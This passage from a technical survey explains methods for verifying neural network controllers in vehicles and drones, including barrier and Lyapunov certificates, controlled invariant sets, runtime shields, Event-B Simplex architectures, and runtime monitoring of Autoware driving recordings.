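A numerical verifier also needs some tolerance at the target, because V(g(x)) − V(x) is exactly zero there. The tutorial's code checks that

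V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001.

V therefore shrinks by at least a tenth in each step, apart from an error of one millionth, and eventually settles at or below 0.00001. The proof shows the system gets very close to the target, but not that it converges to it. Without the term 0.1·V(x), the tolerance would allow V to grow slowly forever.

Computers can search for certificates, often by training a second neural network to serve as h or V. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, that state becomes training data for the certificate, the controller or both. A failed check doesn't show which of the two is at fault, and retraining the controller may require a new certificate. The query also includes the plant's equations.

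In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that verified certificates for neural controllers in continuous time covered only single-layer linear networks. General-purpose solvers were the limiting factor. alpha-beta-CROWN can now check certificate conditions on graphics processors, and N³V might help too, since these conditions are often the kind of nonlinear query it was built for.

### Computing an invariant and its envelope

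An engineer without an envelope can try to compute one, as in the five-cell plant example. The ideal basis is the largest controlled invariant set, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe forever.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, approximate this set from inside and outside. Their algorithm divides the states into boxes and classifies each as inside the set, outside it or undecided. For each box, it looks for one action that keeps every state in the box within the set. There are infinitely many actions, so the algorithm bounds the next state by functions that are linear in the action. These bounds divide the actions into finitely many regions. All actions in a region give the same test result, so the algorithm tests only one from each.

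In these systems, the neural network is part of the plant model and corrects the errors of a simpler formula. A neural controller would still have to pass a refinement check against the resulting envelope. The method also works in discrete time, so the envelope's guarantee does not cover the motion between steps.

### Runtime enforcement

A runtime enforcer, also called a shield, checks each action before the system carries it out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Pre-shields give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, and post-shields replace an unsafe choice.

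For a finite model, an algorithm like the one for the five-cell plant can compute the safe actions in time proportional to the size of the model. The best methods can handle billions of states.

If no action is safe, a shield can limit the risk instead, but the total risk over repeated actions can exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an action has a 10% chance of failure and the controller can take it up to four times. A shield with a 10% risk limit allows the action every time, because the controller could still avoid all further risk afterwards. A controller that takes the action all four times has a 34% chance of failure.

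A shield works with a network of any size, and it can protect a system while the network is still learning. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a hostile one. The shielded drone never collided during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time it took without a shield. But the shield has to run as long as the system does, and in every cycle it needs accurate measurements and an available fallback. It protects only against dangers in its model.

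Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, accounts for that last problem by using monitors derived from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic. While the observed motion fits the plant model, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If the motion stops fitting the model, the safety proof no longer applies, and the learner may try other actions. Prebet and colleagues had to relax this rule on the highway because the simulator deviated from their model so often. Teuber and colleagues describe Justified Speculative Control as closely related to VerSAILLE, but it treats the network as a black box and checks it only during operation.

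VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues published in 2018, generates enforcement software so that a mistake in hand-written monitoring code can't undermine the safety proof. It starts from a hybrid program that someone has proved safe and produces an executable that runs an untrusted controller, checks its actions and switches to a fallback when a check fails. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding, a verified compiler produces the machine code, and proofs connect that code to the hybrid program.

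### Other shields for the highway case study

Bombarda and colleagues built a shield for the agents supplied with the ABZ highway case study. Its basic rule is to brake whenever the car is closer to the one in front than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance. The agents crashed once in 800 runs with the shield and 210 times in 400 runs without it, but 200 of those 210 crashes involved agents trained to crash. The ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200 runs without the shield.

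The one crash with the shield happened with three lanes, where the agent can observe only the four closest cars in front. The car ahead in its own lane wasn't among them until it was too late. Checking twice per second instead of once prevented this crash, and another 50 runs at that rate had no crashes.

The choice of rule greatly affected performance. The most cautious rule always assumes that the car in front is stationary and the controlled car is at top speed. With that rule and one decision per second, the ordinary single-lane agent covered 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without a shield. A version that also accelerates when the road is clear covered 1,440 metres and replaced 40% of the agent's actions. The shield took at most about 30 milliseconds of computing time per decision.

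Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the shield outputs "slower" when the distance is too small. This doesn't prove that the car avoids a collision, because "slower" can make the car used with the supplied agents accelerate. The evidence that the shield prevents crashes comes from the simulations.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), the agent ranks its actions and a shield runs a model checker on each in turn. The shield picks the first action for which the time to collision can't fall below two seconds before the next check. In simulations, it prevented collisions but slightly reduced driving efficiency.

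Looking ahead to the next check is enough only if the condition is an invariant, and the time-to-collision condition isn't. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second with 20 metres between them, both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the shield checks once per second. If the front car brakes for a second while the rear car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 17.5 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second. The time to collision is then 3.5 seconds, so the action passes. But the rear car now needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 62.5, a difference larger than the gap, so a collision is unavoidable if the front car keeps braking. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues would have required the rear car to brake at the start.

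### Safety architectures in Event-B

Refinement can also prove that the software around a neural controller is correct. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) does this for a car that has to pull over and stop at a given place. The design follows the Simplex architecture. An AI controller normally drives, a simple baseline controller can always stop the car in time, and a decision module switches between them.

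They develop the model in three stages. The first requires only that each cycle leave enough distance to stop before the target with comfortable braking. The second introduces the two controllers and the switching rule, and the third describes how the baseline controller cruises and then brakes. They found the correct switching rule while trying to complete the refinement proofs. They had to do all of these proofs by hand because the tool's automatic provers are weak on real numbers.

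The rule looks two cycles ahead and assumes maximum acceleration. Suppose the target is 100 metres away, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and each cycle lasts one second. The car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake comfortably at 4. After one cycle of full acceleration, it would have 79 metres left and need 60.5 metres to stop. After two, it would have 56 metres left and need 72 metres to stop. The rule therefore allows the AI controller's current action, but the baseline controller takes over afterwards.

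This proves nothing about the network, since the same theorem holds if the AI controller picks its accelerations at random. The theorem also assumes that the controller obeys the speed limit, because every event in the model requires the limit to hold. If the network exceeded the limit, its behavior would match no event in the model. Something else, such as a limiter on the network's output, has to enforce the speed limit on the real car.

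Hoang, Sato and colleagues, in *Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems*, use Event-B to develop monitors for networks whose correct output is hard to specify. For a traffic sign classifier, the monitor sharpens the image, runs the classifier again and raises an alarm if the two answers differ. The refinement proof shows that every alarm means at least one answer is wrong, provided that sharpening doesn't change which sign the image shows. Without an alarm, the answer may still be wrong, because the classifier can make the same mistake twice.

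### What each method requires and returns

| | Refinement checking | Reachability analysis | Certificates | Runtime enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed besides the network | An envelope proved safe, usually with an invariant | Plant equations, initial states and a time limit | Plant equations and a candidate function | A rule for safe actions and a fallback |
| Time covered | Unlimited | Up to the limit, or unlimited if the sets stop growing | Unlimited | While the enforcer runs and its model is valid |
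| Plant | In the envelope's proof but not in the query | In every analysis | In every query | In the derivation of the rule |
| Completeness | Mosaic decides the query exactly, but a safe network may break the envelope | A safe system may get an inconclusive result | A safe system may have no certificate of the chosen form | Doesn't apply to the network; the rule may block harmless actions |
| Network size | 512 hidden neurons in the highway study | Limited by the network, the state variables and the number of steps | Limited by the verifier and by the size of any neural certificate | Any |
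| Result of failure | Regions where the network breaks the rule | An inconclusive result or an unsafe run | A state where a condition fails | A replacement action |

The main drawback of refinement checking, shown in the first row, is that someone has to prove an envelope safe before the check can start. For a complicated plant, this may be harder than checking the network. If a quadrotor has no published envelope, an engineer can at least try a reachability tool or train a certificate. Refinement checking is most attractive when an envelope already exists, as it does for cruise control and vertical collision avoidance, and when the network changes often, since every version can reuse the envelope's proof.

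### Using monitors before, during and after operation

The controller monitor in a refinement check can also serve as a shield. If a verifier proves that the network satisfies the monitor everywhere in the invariant, the shield would never intervene there, so the system does not need it as long as the proof's assumptions hold. If the verifier finds violations in a few small regions, a fallback needs to take over only there. In the Simplex design of Kobayashi and colleagues, a similar proof about the AI controller could make switching to the baseline controller unnecessary.

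Runtime checks are still useful for a verified network because the proof depends on the plant model being accurate, and a monitor can detect when the observed motion no longer fits that model.

Engineers can also apply monitors to recorded drives. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) did this for Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving. Autoware's controller, which steers towards a series of waypoints, is conventional. But the monitor uses only the car's state, the waypoints and the controller's commands, so the same approach could work for a neural controller.

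Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove two properties of a simplified model of the car. First, the car stays within a band around the arc to the waypoint, and its speed is in the desired range whenever it reaches the waypoint. Second, from any state reached with the car moving and the waypoint ahead, some sequence of permitted actions takes the car to the waypoint.

Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators and checked whether each stretch of driving met the model's conditions. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84% of the stretches met them in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, the figures fell to 64% and 44%. The safety proof applies only to stretches that meet the conditions.

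Every stretch that met the conditions also reached its waypoint. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that some permitted sequence of actions reaches the waypoint, and Autoware's controller may choose another. The analysis left out stretches whose recordings didn't cover the whole path to the waypoint, which could have hidden some failures. The monitor ran only on recordings, so it couldn't correct the violations it found. Ishii considers the monitor fast enough to run during a drive and leaves enforcement to future work.
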